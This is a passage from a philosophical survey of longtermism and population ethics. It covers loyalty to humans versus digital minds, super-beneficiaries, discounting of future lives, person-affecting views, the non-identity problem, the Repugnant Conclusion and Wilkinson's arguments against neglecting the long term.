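Other philosophers want artificial successors without wanting humans to disappear. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but propose artificial successors as insurance in case we fail. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If he is right, creating artificial minds may benefit present people as well as require a sacrifice from them.

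### Loyalty to our own kind

The most influential reply to arguments like Shiller's comes from an earlier work, *The Human Prejudice* (2006), in which the English philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving human beings special consideration simply because they are human.

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People who favour humans therefore need not claim that humans matter more to the universe, only that they are "more important to us". Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves invented facts about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas "it's a human being" is a reason without such support. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational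 or self-aware they are. Those qualities are no better a basis for concern, because if they matter only because we value them, we value being human too.

Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens, much better than we are at running peaceful societies, who offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He next supposes that the aliens, who are fair and well informed, decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who believes that moral principles must be acceptable to any rational being might have to agree with them. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side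 are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Singer answers the question with "I'm on the side that does what is right", though he finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide that humans had to go. Savulescu thinks self-interest might justify resistance, but also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that self-interest is irrelevant, because Williams asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified without loyalty to humans.

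They also disagree about the impartial observer, an imaginary figure whom many utilitarians use to correct for bias. Williams argues that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that an impartial observer would feel the happiness too. Grau answers that the happiness would hardly console anyone in such great torment. He may be right about how a human being would react, but it does not follow that the world contains more bad than good.

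Williams shows that loyalty to our species is a coherent reason, but not how strong it is, and Grau says he does not try to settle this. Loyalty to a family can justify feeding one's own child first, but not stealing a neighbour's food. Similarly, loyalty to humans might entitle us to a continued place in the world, but not to all of it.

It is also unclear whom this loyalty would exclude. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. He expects that most of us would not be very bothered, and infers that species membership does not matter. Grau replies that our everyday idea of a human being, which is looser than a biologist's, would include the silicon people. But then that idea might also come to include artificial minds that had grown up among us. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an AI adviser or personal assistant could be closer to us socially than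 a stranger on the other side of the world. They also warn that people once used similar appeals to their own kind to justify oppressing other human groups.

Williams notes that no other creature on Earth can now cite its species membership as a reason. Digital minds could do so, and humans would have to answer them.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even if humans survive alongside digital minds, the two groups may compete for resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require everyone to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be such beings. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A "super-patient" would have higher moral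 status than a human, so an equal amount of suffering would count for more, but they largely set aside this more controversial possibility.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could gain more than humans from the same resources. Some depend on a particular theory of well-being, but needing fewer resources to live would matter on almost any theory. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Copying a digital mind takes only hardware, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. On fast hardware, a digital mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

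Their pleasures could also be more intense than ours. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters as much to its reproductive success. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Designers of new minds would not have to copy that imbalance.

Once super-beneficiaries exist, the total view implies that humans should transfer all their resources to them and, if humans are no longer useful, let themselves die out. Ordinary principles of equality would also leave humans with very little. If eight trillion digital minds of equal moral status shared a country with eight billion humans, humans would have about 0.1% of the votes, and an equal basic income might be too small for a human to live on. Distributing the money where it did the most good would be even worse for humans, because the amount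 that buys a human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

Humans could refuse to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that the threat to human interests gives humans a moral reason to oppose creating them. A person-affecting view can support this refusal. But on views that value good new lives, never creating super-beneficiaries might itself be an existential catastrophe, because the future would contain far less well-being than it could have.

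Shulman and Bostrom recommend that humans and super-beneficiaries share resources. On the total view, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, this division could be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. The 90% figure depends on that growth. Humans would have as much as they have today only once total resources had grown 10,000-fold, so the same division now would be ruinous for humans.

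Percentages also obscure how much a strict believer in the total view would give up. In a future that could support 10⁴⁵ lives, 0.01% of the resources could support 10⁴¹ lives. Shulman and Bostrom defend the division as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, whether or not it is the best outcome in theory.

The rules that protect humans would also have to be fair to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They test each rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes, governments would probably require a permit, or a deposit to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves to win elections, they might have to share their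 vote with their copies. By this test, similar limits on digital minds would not be discriminatory.

To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the protections for humans, including when they design later generations. They recognise that shaping a child's desires in this way before birth would trouble many people. They reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and could add respect for humans without causing the mind any inner conflict. Such a design would help prevent misery among the digital minds, but their approval would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair if the humans who benefit from it had designed them to approve.

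## Whether people count for less because they live later

Every estimate of future lives so far has given a person born in 100,000 years the same weight as a person alive today. Economists who advise governments usually discount later costs and benefits, which means giving them less weight. Over long periods, even a low discount rate reduces that weight to almost nothing. Economists have several reasons to discount, and only one implies that later people matter less.

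### Four reasons to discount

The standard formula, r = δ + ηg, goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. Here r is the annual rate at which extra consumption loses value the later it comes, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. δ is pure time preference.

The product ηg accounts for growth. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are. With η at 1, an extra dollar will do them about a seventh as much good as it does us. This is a reason to favour poorer people over richer ones, whenever they live, so economists who rely on it have to accept what it implies about redistribution today. The climate economist Nicholas Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor pressed this point against William Nordhaus, as Beard and Kaczmarek recount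 in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. If η is 3, someone with a fifth of a wealthy person's resources gains 125 times as much from a dollar, so a transfer from the wealthy person to the poorer one would do good even if 99% of the money were lost on the way. Growth gives no reason to discount lives, since a rich person's death is no less bad than a poor person's.

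Uncertainty is another reason. In *The Further Future*, an essay from 1983, Parfit separates two questions: whether predictions about distant times are less likely to be correct, and whether a correct prediction counts for less because it concerns a distant time. Suppose that radioactive waste might escape in 400 years. People may have found a remedy by then, which is a reason to expect fewer deaths. But a discount rate of 5% a year makes one death next year outweigh nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years, even if nobody finds a remedy. (Parfit's own figure is a billion, which at 5% would take about 425 years.)

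Future benefits are also worth less if humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone, while Nordhaus used 1.5%. Even Stern's figure is high. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that at such a risk, a person would be more likely to die in human extinction than in a car crash. Discounting for extinction doesn't treat later people as less important. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity With Extinction Discounting* (2020), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern give conditions under which a society can coherently aim to maximize the expected total well-being of all generations, weighting each equally.

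### How extinction risk makes people impatient

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model this kind of discounting in *The Paradox of Doom*. Each year a person has a probability m of dying, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it, and doesn't care which risk might prevent that. Someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own can offset the risk of their own death by having children. If births exactly replace deaths, the factor becomes 1 − M, because extinction would kill the children too.

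Suppose m is 1% and M is 0.1%. The selfish person then discounts by about 1.1% a year and the family-minded person by 0.1%. If both come to believe that M is 1%, the selfish person's rate rises to 2%, while the family-minded person's rises tenfold, to 1%. The family-minded person used to discount the value of a sea wall that pays off in 50 years by 5%, and now discounts it by about 40%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. They suggest this as one reason societies spend so little on prevention.

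They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception covers most of the relevant cases, because the purpose of such spending is to lower M. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore include only the background risk in the discount rate, which is the part that the decision cannot change. Some of the paradox remains, because a measure that removes only this year's danger protects an expected future of 1,000 years if M is 0.1%, but only 100 years if M is 1%.

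### The case against pure time preference

Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception for uncertainty, both about the effects of our acts and about whether anyone will be there to feel them. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. (Elsewhere he wrote more cheerfully that the world will one day cool and die, but that the present value of this event, at compound discount, is almost nothing.)

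In a 1992 paper, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that each of the usual defences of discounting appeals to something that only tends to go with time, such as wealth or uncertainty, and that policymakers should count that thing directly. They also asked readers to consider discounting from the later person's point of view, by imagining a young person who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year over 2,000 years, one of Cleopatra's contemporaries would count for as much as 440 million people today.

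Pure time preference also gives different weights to people who are alive at the same time. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that it gives an older person's lifetime more weight than a younger person's. At a rate of 3% a year, a mother's lifetime counts about twice as much as that of a daughter born 25 years later. Anyone who wants to favour present people over future people therefore needs a different principle.

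Economists disagree about the value of δ. In a survey of about 200 experts on discounting, published by Moritz Drupp and colleagues in 2018, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%. The table shows what different rates imply, including for a future of 10¹⁴ lives spread evenly over a million years.

| Pure time preference per year | Deaths in 500 years that equal one now | Deaths in 1,000 years that equal one now | Weight of 10¹⁴ future lives, in present lives |
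|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 100 billion |
| 0.5% | 12 | 147 | 20 billion |
| 1% | 145 | 21,000 | 10 billion |
| 1.5% | 1,710 | 2.9 million | 7 billion |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future counts for as much as 100 years at full weight. Extinction would then be equivalent to losing 18 billion lives, 8 billion present and 10 billion future. The donor's $10,000 gift could lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, so its expected value would be 1.8 lives, slightly less than the two children the nets would save. Without discounting, the gift's expected value would be 10,000 lives.

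Discounting weakens the argument less if the future becomes very populous soon. Newberry estimates that a settled Solar System would support 10¹⁹ lives per century. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a century's lives would still count for about 5 × 10¹⁴ present ones if people settled it within 1,000 years. If settlement took 10,000 years, they would count for less than one. Whether Bostrom's conclusion holds under some discounting, as he hopes, therefore depends on how soon settlement begins.

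### Partiality towards the living

People can care more about some lives than others without thinking those lives are worth more. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, observes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else but doesn't think other people have lower moral status. He asks whether each generation may likewise favour those who come soon after it. Its children are closer kin than its grandchildren, and later descendants are more distant still. Its concern would fade with distance in the family tree, which usually increases with time.

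Parfit had already noted a limit to discounting based on kinship. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so as it fades, a descendant's weight should fall only to that of a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate instead keeps reducing that weight toward zero. Mogensen accepts Parfit's limit and applies it to a rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, one person alive now counts for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Kinship could justify this only if we also valued one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers an excessive degree of clan loyalty.

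For eight billion present people to matter as much as 10¹⁴ future people, each would have to count for 12,500 of them. With 10²⁴ future people, each would have to count for 125 trillion. A smaller preference for present people is enough to change some decisions. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, asteroid detection does 12 times as much good per dollar as bednets if there will be 10¹⁸ future lives, so anyone who gives present people more than 12 times the weight should choose bednets. In their AI safety example, choosing bednets would require a weight of 4,000 even with only 10¹⁴ future lives.

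Mogensen thinks that the limits on partiality mostly stop applying when humanity acts as a whole, as it might on climate change. In his example, two mothers can together save two of three drowning people: one mother's son, the other's daughter and a stranger. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, all living people together might have reason to put the next generation first, since it consists of their children. From this standpoint there are no living strangers to compare distant descendants with, so the test that ruled out 1,710 to one no longer applies. But that does not justify a ratio of 12,500 to one, since few people would think that the two mothers should save their children if it meant leaving 25,000 strangers to drown.

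*Eigenism* (Hendrycks 2026) proposes a theory, meant for both humans and AI systems, that does allow ratios this large. On this theory, an agent should weight each being's well-being by how much of the agent's own identity that being carries, such as shared memories, values and projects. These connections weaken as information is lost over time, so people a million years from now would have little claim on us. By Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, an only child counts about 135 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. That ratio is far larger than 12,500, but it also means that one child outweighs all 7.8 billion foreign strangers alive today about 17 times over. Hendrycks adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers and to support policies that help millions of them. Still, a theory that gives so little weight to most present people is hardly a good basis for defending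 their interests against those of future people.

Some defenders of longtermism accept moderate partiality toward present people. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, reports that MacAskill gives them extra weight because we have special ties to them and owe them something in return for what they do for us. Bramble, who rejects longtermism on other grounds, doubts that we have any such reasons to favor present people.

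### A fair share of the burden

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that fairness supports a preference for present well-being. People alive now can get help only from each other, while future people can get help both from us and from one another. They compare this to a mining disaster in which miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can cross from A to B but not from B to A. If the rescuers in A treated everyone's claims as equal, the miners in B would receive more care in total, so Beard and Kaczmarek think the rescuers in A should give priority to the miners in their own shaft.

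Beard and Kaczmarek also want to limit what people can be required to sacrifice for the sake of efficiency. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment, open only to the first generation, that yields a small benefit to every later one. Without time preference, almost any sacrifice by the first generation would be worthwhile, because infinitely many generations would gain. Arrow thought this put an unacceptable strain on the people who have to make the sacrifice. Beard and Kaczmarek propose that present people should have to make such sacrifices only when the benefits exceed what the same resources would earn at the long-term rate of interest.

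Beard and Kaczmarek nevertheless believe that a preference for present well-being leaves the case against existential risk largely intact. Without this preference, losing 0.01% of all well-being in 100,000 years might be as bad as losing half of it today, if the future population is large enough. The preference makes small improvements to a distant age matter much less, but the loss of the whole future still matters greatly. It also weakens the case for reaching that age quickly, and they think many existential risks come from rushing towards advanced technology.

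They call the weakening of the case for preventing extinction "relatively small and unimportant", but they don't specify a discount rate. At 1% a year, the loss from extinction falls from 100 trillion lives to 18 billion. That is still more than twice the loss of everyone now alive, so preventing extinction is still important, but it no longer outweighs every other use of money. The argument from fairness supports their conclusion better. It gives priority to present people because later people can rely on other helpers, but if humanity goes extinct this century, there will be no later helpers.

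### Rights without equal status

Most of these views give everyone the same moral status and disagree about what follows. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, denies that distant future people are our moral equals, but argues that they already have rights against us. Suppose we spend money on trivial comforts instead of preventing climate damage that would occur in 2,000 years, and a later generation happens to solve the problem. Floris thinks we still wronged the people we put in danger, and that we did so when we made the choice. He concludes that they have some moral status now, because they are "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist.

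He ranks the status of expected persons below that of actual persons. The chance to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is valuable, and he infers that the education is worth more than the chance. Similarly, being an expected person matters only because being a person matters. The inequality is temporary, since future people will have full status once they exist.

One objection to that last point is that the harm will reach these people when they have full status, so it is unclear why their lower status today should decide how much it counts. Floris's answer depends on his view that the wrong happens when we act. People who judge the choice by how it affects its victims will probably not be persuaded.

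The strength of a right also depends on the interest it protects, so lower status matters less in practice than one might expect. Floris would put protecting people in the far future from severe climate damage before trivial comforts for people today. But if the same money could feed present people who are chronically undernourished, and the interests at stake were equally weighty, he would feed them. He concludes that the far future can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key one, which rules out strong longtermism. His examples compare kinds of interest, however, and do not settle what to do when future people vastly outnumber present ones. The rights he describes, such as rights to a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, protect people who are likely to exist. He does not argue that anyone has a right to be born.

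## Whether it is good to bring happy people into existence

It may be good to bring happy people into existence even if nobody has a right to be born. The total view implies that it is, and the largest estimates of how bad extinction would be depend on that claim. But many people who would do a great deal to save a stranger's life see no loss when a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy.

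### Making people happy and making happy people

The classic defence of this attitude is Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answers a common objection that utilitarianism would oblige us to have as many children as possible so long as they were happy. Narveson thinks this misreads the theory. On his reading, utilitarians want each person to be as happy as possible *if* that person exists, so a childless couple have not failed to make anyone happy.

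Narveson imagines a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks parents make the same mistake if they argue that a happy child would increase the general happiness. The child is not happier than before either, because it did not exist before. He compares creating people in order to benefit them to making promises in order to keep them. We ought to keep our promises, but we have no duty to make as many as we can.

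Narveson accepts a duty not to create miserable people but denies any duty to create happy people for their own sake. He argues that a duty to prevent suffering is broken only if someone suffers, so a couple can break it by knowingly having a wretched child but not by remaining childless. He allows that people might have a duty to have children if the existing population would otherwise suffer. He applies the same reasoning to the species, concluding that a universe with people in it is not in itself morally better than one without, and that preferring it is a matter of taste.

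In 1973 Narveson condensed this into a slogan that contrasts "making people happy", which we favour, with "making happy people", which leaves us neutral. Two principles have grown out of it:

- The *intuition of neutrality*, as the philosopher John Broome formulates it, is that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. Most versions apply only if her well-being falls within a neutral range, which often starts at zero (a life neither good nor bad for the person) and has no upper limit.
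- The *procreation asymmetry* concerns choices about creating people that affect nobody else. As Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines it, we ought not to create people whose lives would certainly be bad, and we may create people whose lives would certainly be good but do not have to.

Someone can accept Thomas's asymmetry, which is a claim about duty, and still reject neutrality, which is a claim about value. They can hold that happy new people make the world better but that nobody has a duty to create them.

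### A thousand years and no children

The two principles have very different implications for how much extinction matters. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* compares a Good Future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives with an Extinct Future that has none. On the total view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with the same chance of the Good Future would be worth ten times the well-being of everyone now alive. The asymmetry would permit people choosing directly between the two futures to choose extinction.

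Most imagined extinctions also kill billions of people, so it is hard to tell what we think about the loss of future generations by itself. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines an extinction that kills no one. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last person dies.

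Nobody in this story is worse off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome cannot be worse, and an act cannot be wrong, if it is worse for no one, so there is nothing bad about this ending and nothing wrong with choosing it. On this view, an ordinary extinction is bad only for the people alive at the time, so the donor does more good by buying nets. Parfit thinks the strict view is deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, though he grants that this isn't obvious. We may well doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

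In defence of the asymmetry, Simon Knutsson, following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, objects that cases like this bring in irrelevant intuitions about preserving species, cultures, traditions and knowledge. People may regret the end of history for those reasons and still see no value in extra happy lives. Johann Frick, for example, defends humanity's survival without appealing to the good of adding people. The thousand-year case therefore counts against the strict view, but it doesn't show that the ending is bad because of the missing lives.

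### The non-identity problem

Parfit's main objection to the strict view comes from cases where the number of people stays the same. In one, Ruth is pregnant, and without a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at 40 instead of living to 80. Refusing the treatment would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for her child.

Suppose Clare is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease and die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she conceives now, her child has no complaint, because his life is well worth living and he would never have existed had she waited. The non-identity problem is that her choice seems bad even though it is worse for nobody.

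Parfit compares Clare with Sarah, all of whose possible children would have the disease. Most people think Sarah may have a child, whose 40 years would be good ones. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so harm to Clare's child or a violation of his rights can't explain why her choice is wrong. The explanation must involve the healthier child she could have had instead.

The problem grows with time because small changes in people's lives affect when they conceive, and so which children they have. Within a few centuries, two different policies lead to entirely different populations. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy whose floods and heat waves will kill many people several centuries from now. Under the more expensive policy, those people would never have been born. The strict view implies that the cheap policy doesn't make things worse and cannot be wrong.

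The philosopher David Boonin agrees that such choices make things go worse but denies that they are wrong. He compares them to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child. Parfit answers that this comparison raises a separate question about how much morality can demand. He thinks that if Clare could wait without burdening anyone or violating any rights, it would be wrong for her not to.

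Under a weaker person-affecting principle, an outcome that is worse for people is *in one way* worse, though not necessarily worse overall. This principle also has odd implications. Suppose that in the first of three outcomes, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Mary never exists, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In the third, only Ruth and Jill exist, and they live to 30 and 10. If nothing else matters, the first outcome is worse than the second because Kate lives ten years less, and the second is worse than the third because Ruth lives five years less. Yet the total years lived fall with each supposed improvement, from 120 to 85 to 40. The mistake is to count only effects on people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared.

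These cases make the strict view very hard to accept when applied to climate policy or to how well future people will live. They give less support to the claim that extinction is bad, because someone can consistently think it better that any future people live well and still be neutral about how many there are.

### Benefits without a comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit applied to Clare's case an impersonal principle that, of two populations of the same size, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. By 2017 he thought this had been a mistake, because many people believe that this part of morality must be about what is good or bad for someone. He replaced it with his Wide Principle, which holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is *less good for people*, meaning that it benefits people less than the other outcome would have benefited people. Clare's choice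 is worse because 40 years benefit one child less than 80 years would have benefited another.

One argument for bringing happy people into existence assumes that existence can benefit them. The usual objection is that a benefit makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and a person who never existed would have had no level of well-being. Parfit replies that most benefits are intrinsic. On his view, friendship is good in itself, whatever the alternative, and so is a happy life. He gives the example of Sam, who will suffer for fifty years if he exists. Being born to that life would surely be bad for Sam, even though there would have been no Sam for whom non-existence was better. Anyone who accepts this already believes that people can be harmed without being made worse off than they would otherwise have been, and Parfit thinks they cannot plausibly deny that people can be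 benefited in the same way. At most, they can say that reasons to avoid harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

A defender of the asymmetry can instead argue that if we create Sam, he can complain, whereas if we fail to create a happy person, nobody can. Parfit grants that this has some force but says that morality involves more than leaving nobody with a complaint. People whom we bring into good lives, for example, have reason to be grateful.

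The Wide Principle implies that the choice in the thousand-year case is bad, because the long lives are much less good for those who have them than humanity's survival would be for vast numbers of later people. But Parfit allows some partiality towards the living. Suppose Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or cause Jane, who would live to 80, to exist later instead of Sally, who would live to 60. Parfit thinks we might be right to help Jack, just as we may save our own child before several strangers, even though the outcome would be worse. He warns that if every generation did the same, they might together wreck the Earth.

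### The Repugnant Conclusion

If it is good for people to exist and live well, it might seem that more of them is always better. Parfit showed in 1984 that this leads to the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any large population with a very high quality of life, there is a much larger one that would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion, and many philosophers consider that its most serious problem.

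Parfit's 2017 paper compares two outcomes using rough numbers. In one, a million people each have well-being of 1,000, for a total of one billion. In the other, a hundred billion people each have well-being of 1, so their lives are barely worth living. The second total is a hundred times larger, so the total view ranks that outcome higher.

In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky adds a version that is even harder to accept. He compares a world of 10¹⁸ flourishing people with one that contains 10¹⁸ people in horrible suffering and a far larger number whose lives are only just worth living. If that larger group is big enough, the total view implies that the second world is better. Karnofsky writes the essay as a debate between two sides of himself, and his utilitarian side accepts even this conclusion, arguing that every alternative is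 at least as strange.

Parfit tried to preserve the value of new lives while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Under his final proposal, the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more *together*, and in another way better if it benefits *each* person more. Suppose a hundred billion people get a hundred times as much in total as a smaller group, but each of them gets a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks the loss to each person plausibly outweighs the gain in total. He gives no formula for weighing the two, and admits that his principle might still be used as a premise in more complicated arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion.

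The Dual Principle also complicates Parfit's own verdict on the thousand-year case, because those who choose the long life each benefit much more than someone who lives to 80. If every year of life counts equally, eight billion people living for a thousand years enjoy eight trillion years in total. A future of 10¹⁴ lives of 80 years contains a thousand times as many. Ending history would therefore give each person about twelve times as many years but make the total a thousand times smaller. Parfit can still call it the worse outcome, but the larger total alone can't justify that verdict.

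The Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to doubt the total view but only a weak reason to be indifferent to extinction. It compares a small population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living, whereas the question about extinction compares people who may live very well with nobody at all.

### What neutrality swallows

Karnofsky uses three worlds to challenge the view that extra lives don't count, which may appeal to those who want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In world A, five billion future people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. In world B, those people's lives rate 8.1, and another five billion people have lives that rate 7. In world C, all ten billion have lives that rate 8. World B seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the added people have good lives. World C seems better than B, since it is fairer and has more well-being. It follows that C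 is better than A, and the only difference between them is five billion extra happy people.

Someone committed to neutrality has to deny one of these steps. They usually say that two worlds that differ only by an extra happy life are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. So B is not better than A, because the extra people cancel the gain to the original five billion. Broome objects that this makes neutrality "greedy", because extra lives that were supposed to make no difference cancel gains and losses to other people.

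Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, illustrates this with a small example. The numbers are levels of well-being.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

By neutrality, E is not worse than D, because it only adds a person. F is better than E, because it is more equal and has a larger total. F therefore cannot be worse than D, although the second person has lost a unit of well-being and the only other change is that someone new exists. A gain can likewise fail to make an outcome better. F is no better than G, and E is worse than F, so E cannot be better than G, even though the second person is better off in E and nobody is worse off.

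Broome argues that global warming will probably have a large effect on how many people are born, so anyone who believes in neutrality must conclude that warming is "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele thinks Broome assumes an especially "greedy" version of neutrality, in which changes in the number of people can cancel out a great deal of other harm or benefit. Neutrality cancels out less if it is combined with the total view for populations of the same size.

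Even this milder version does little to counter longtermism. It implies that enough extra people with good lives can offset any loss to people alive now, so that the loss no longer makes the outcome worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in a 2022 review that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". He also believes, like most people, that world peace is better than human extinction. Steele points out that neutrality also threatens that belief. Suppose people alive today die early but trillions of extremely happy people come later. Neutrality implies that this future is not better than extinction. But if the later people are happy enough, this future is better than a peaceful world with as many people who are somewhat less happy. The peaceful world therefore cannot be better than extinction either.

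Steele, who returned to the subject in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), considers this cancelling of gains arguably the most disturbing feature of neutrality. In her abstract for the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), she advises opponents of longtermism to challenge its factual assumptions instead of its moral ones. The cancelling of gains is a serious objection to neutrality as a claim about value, but it does not apply to people who deny only that we have a *duty* to create happy lives.

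### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* (2023) makes a more systematic case against ignoring later generations. He sets out to show what else critics would have to give up if they rejected longtermism on moral grounds alone, regardless of how large the future is or how much we can affect it.

He first grants three assumptions that make longtermism harder to defend: that we can always benefit everyone alive today for certain, that any attempt to improve the far future has at most a one in 1,000 chance of working, and that success would change the identities of all the people it helps. *In-Principle Longtermism* is the claim that, even under these assumptions, there is at least one possible case in which trying to improve the far future is better than the certain benefit to people alive today. Critics who reject longtermism whatever the facts must deny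 this claim.

Wilkinson first compares two outcomes, setting the risk aside. In *Great Present, Okay Future*, people alive today have great lives, and a much larger number of later people have lives that are okay but worth living. In *Okay Present, Great Future*, the same present people have okay lives, and a large number of different later people have great ones. Wilkinson gives three arguments that the second outcome is sometimes better. Many critics will want to say that it never is, because it is worse for present people and better for nobody who would have existed anyway.

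Under *Average-Total-Equality Dominance*, an outcome is better if it has more total well-being, higher average well-being and less inequality. The Great Future meets all three conditions if enough people live in it. Wilkinson admits that a critic could do without this principle, as some existing theories do.

The argument from Anonymity compares two outcomes, each with one present person and two future people, where 1 stands for a great life and 0 for an okay one. In Great Present, Okay Future, the present person has 1 and the future people have 0 each. In Okay Present, Great Future, the present person has 0 and two different future people have 1 each. According to Anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which life, so the second outcome is exactly as good as a third in which the same people as in the first have 1, 1 and 0. By Same-Person Pareto, if the same people exist in two outcomes, and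 some are better off in one and none are worse off, that one is better. The third outcome is therefore better than the first. If "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z), Okay Present, Great Future is also better than Great Present, Okay Future. A critic must reject Anonymity, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity, and those who favour actual people over possible ones will readily reject Anonymity.

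Wilkinson therefore replaces Anonymity with Same-Number Comparability, which is much harder to deny. It requires only that two outcomes with equally many people be comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equally good. The argument uses three outcomes, each with three people drawn from a pool of six.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | great | okay | okay | – | – | – |
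| Second | okay | – | – | great | great | – |
| Third | – | great | – | okay | – | okay |

Any two of these outcomes have one person in common. Ann is better off in the first than in the second, Dee in the second than in the third, and Ben in the third than in the first. A critic who always sides with the person who exists either way must say that the first is at least as good as the second, the second as the third, and the third as the first. (By Same-Person Pareto, it makes no difference when these people live, so the shared person can always represent the present generation.) By transitivity, all three are equally good. Now suppose Cal's life in the first outcome is great instead of okay. This improved outcome is better than the original, and so better than the third. But Ben, the only person in both, is worse off in the improved outcome than in the third, and everyone else in the improved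 outcome has a great life. The critic rejected this kind of verdict, and so must drop Same-Number Comparability, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity.

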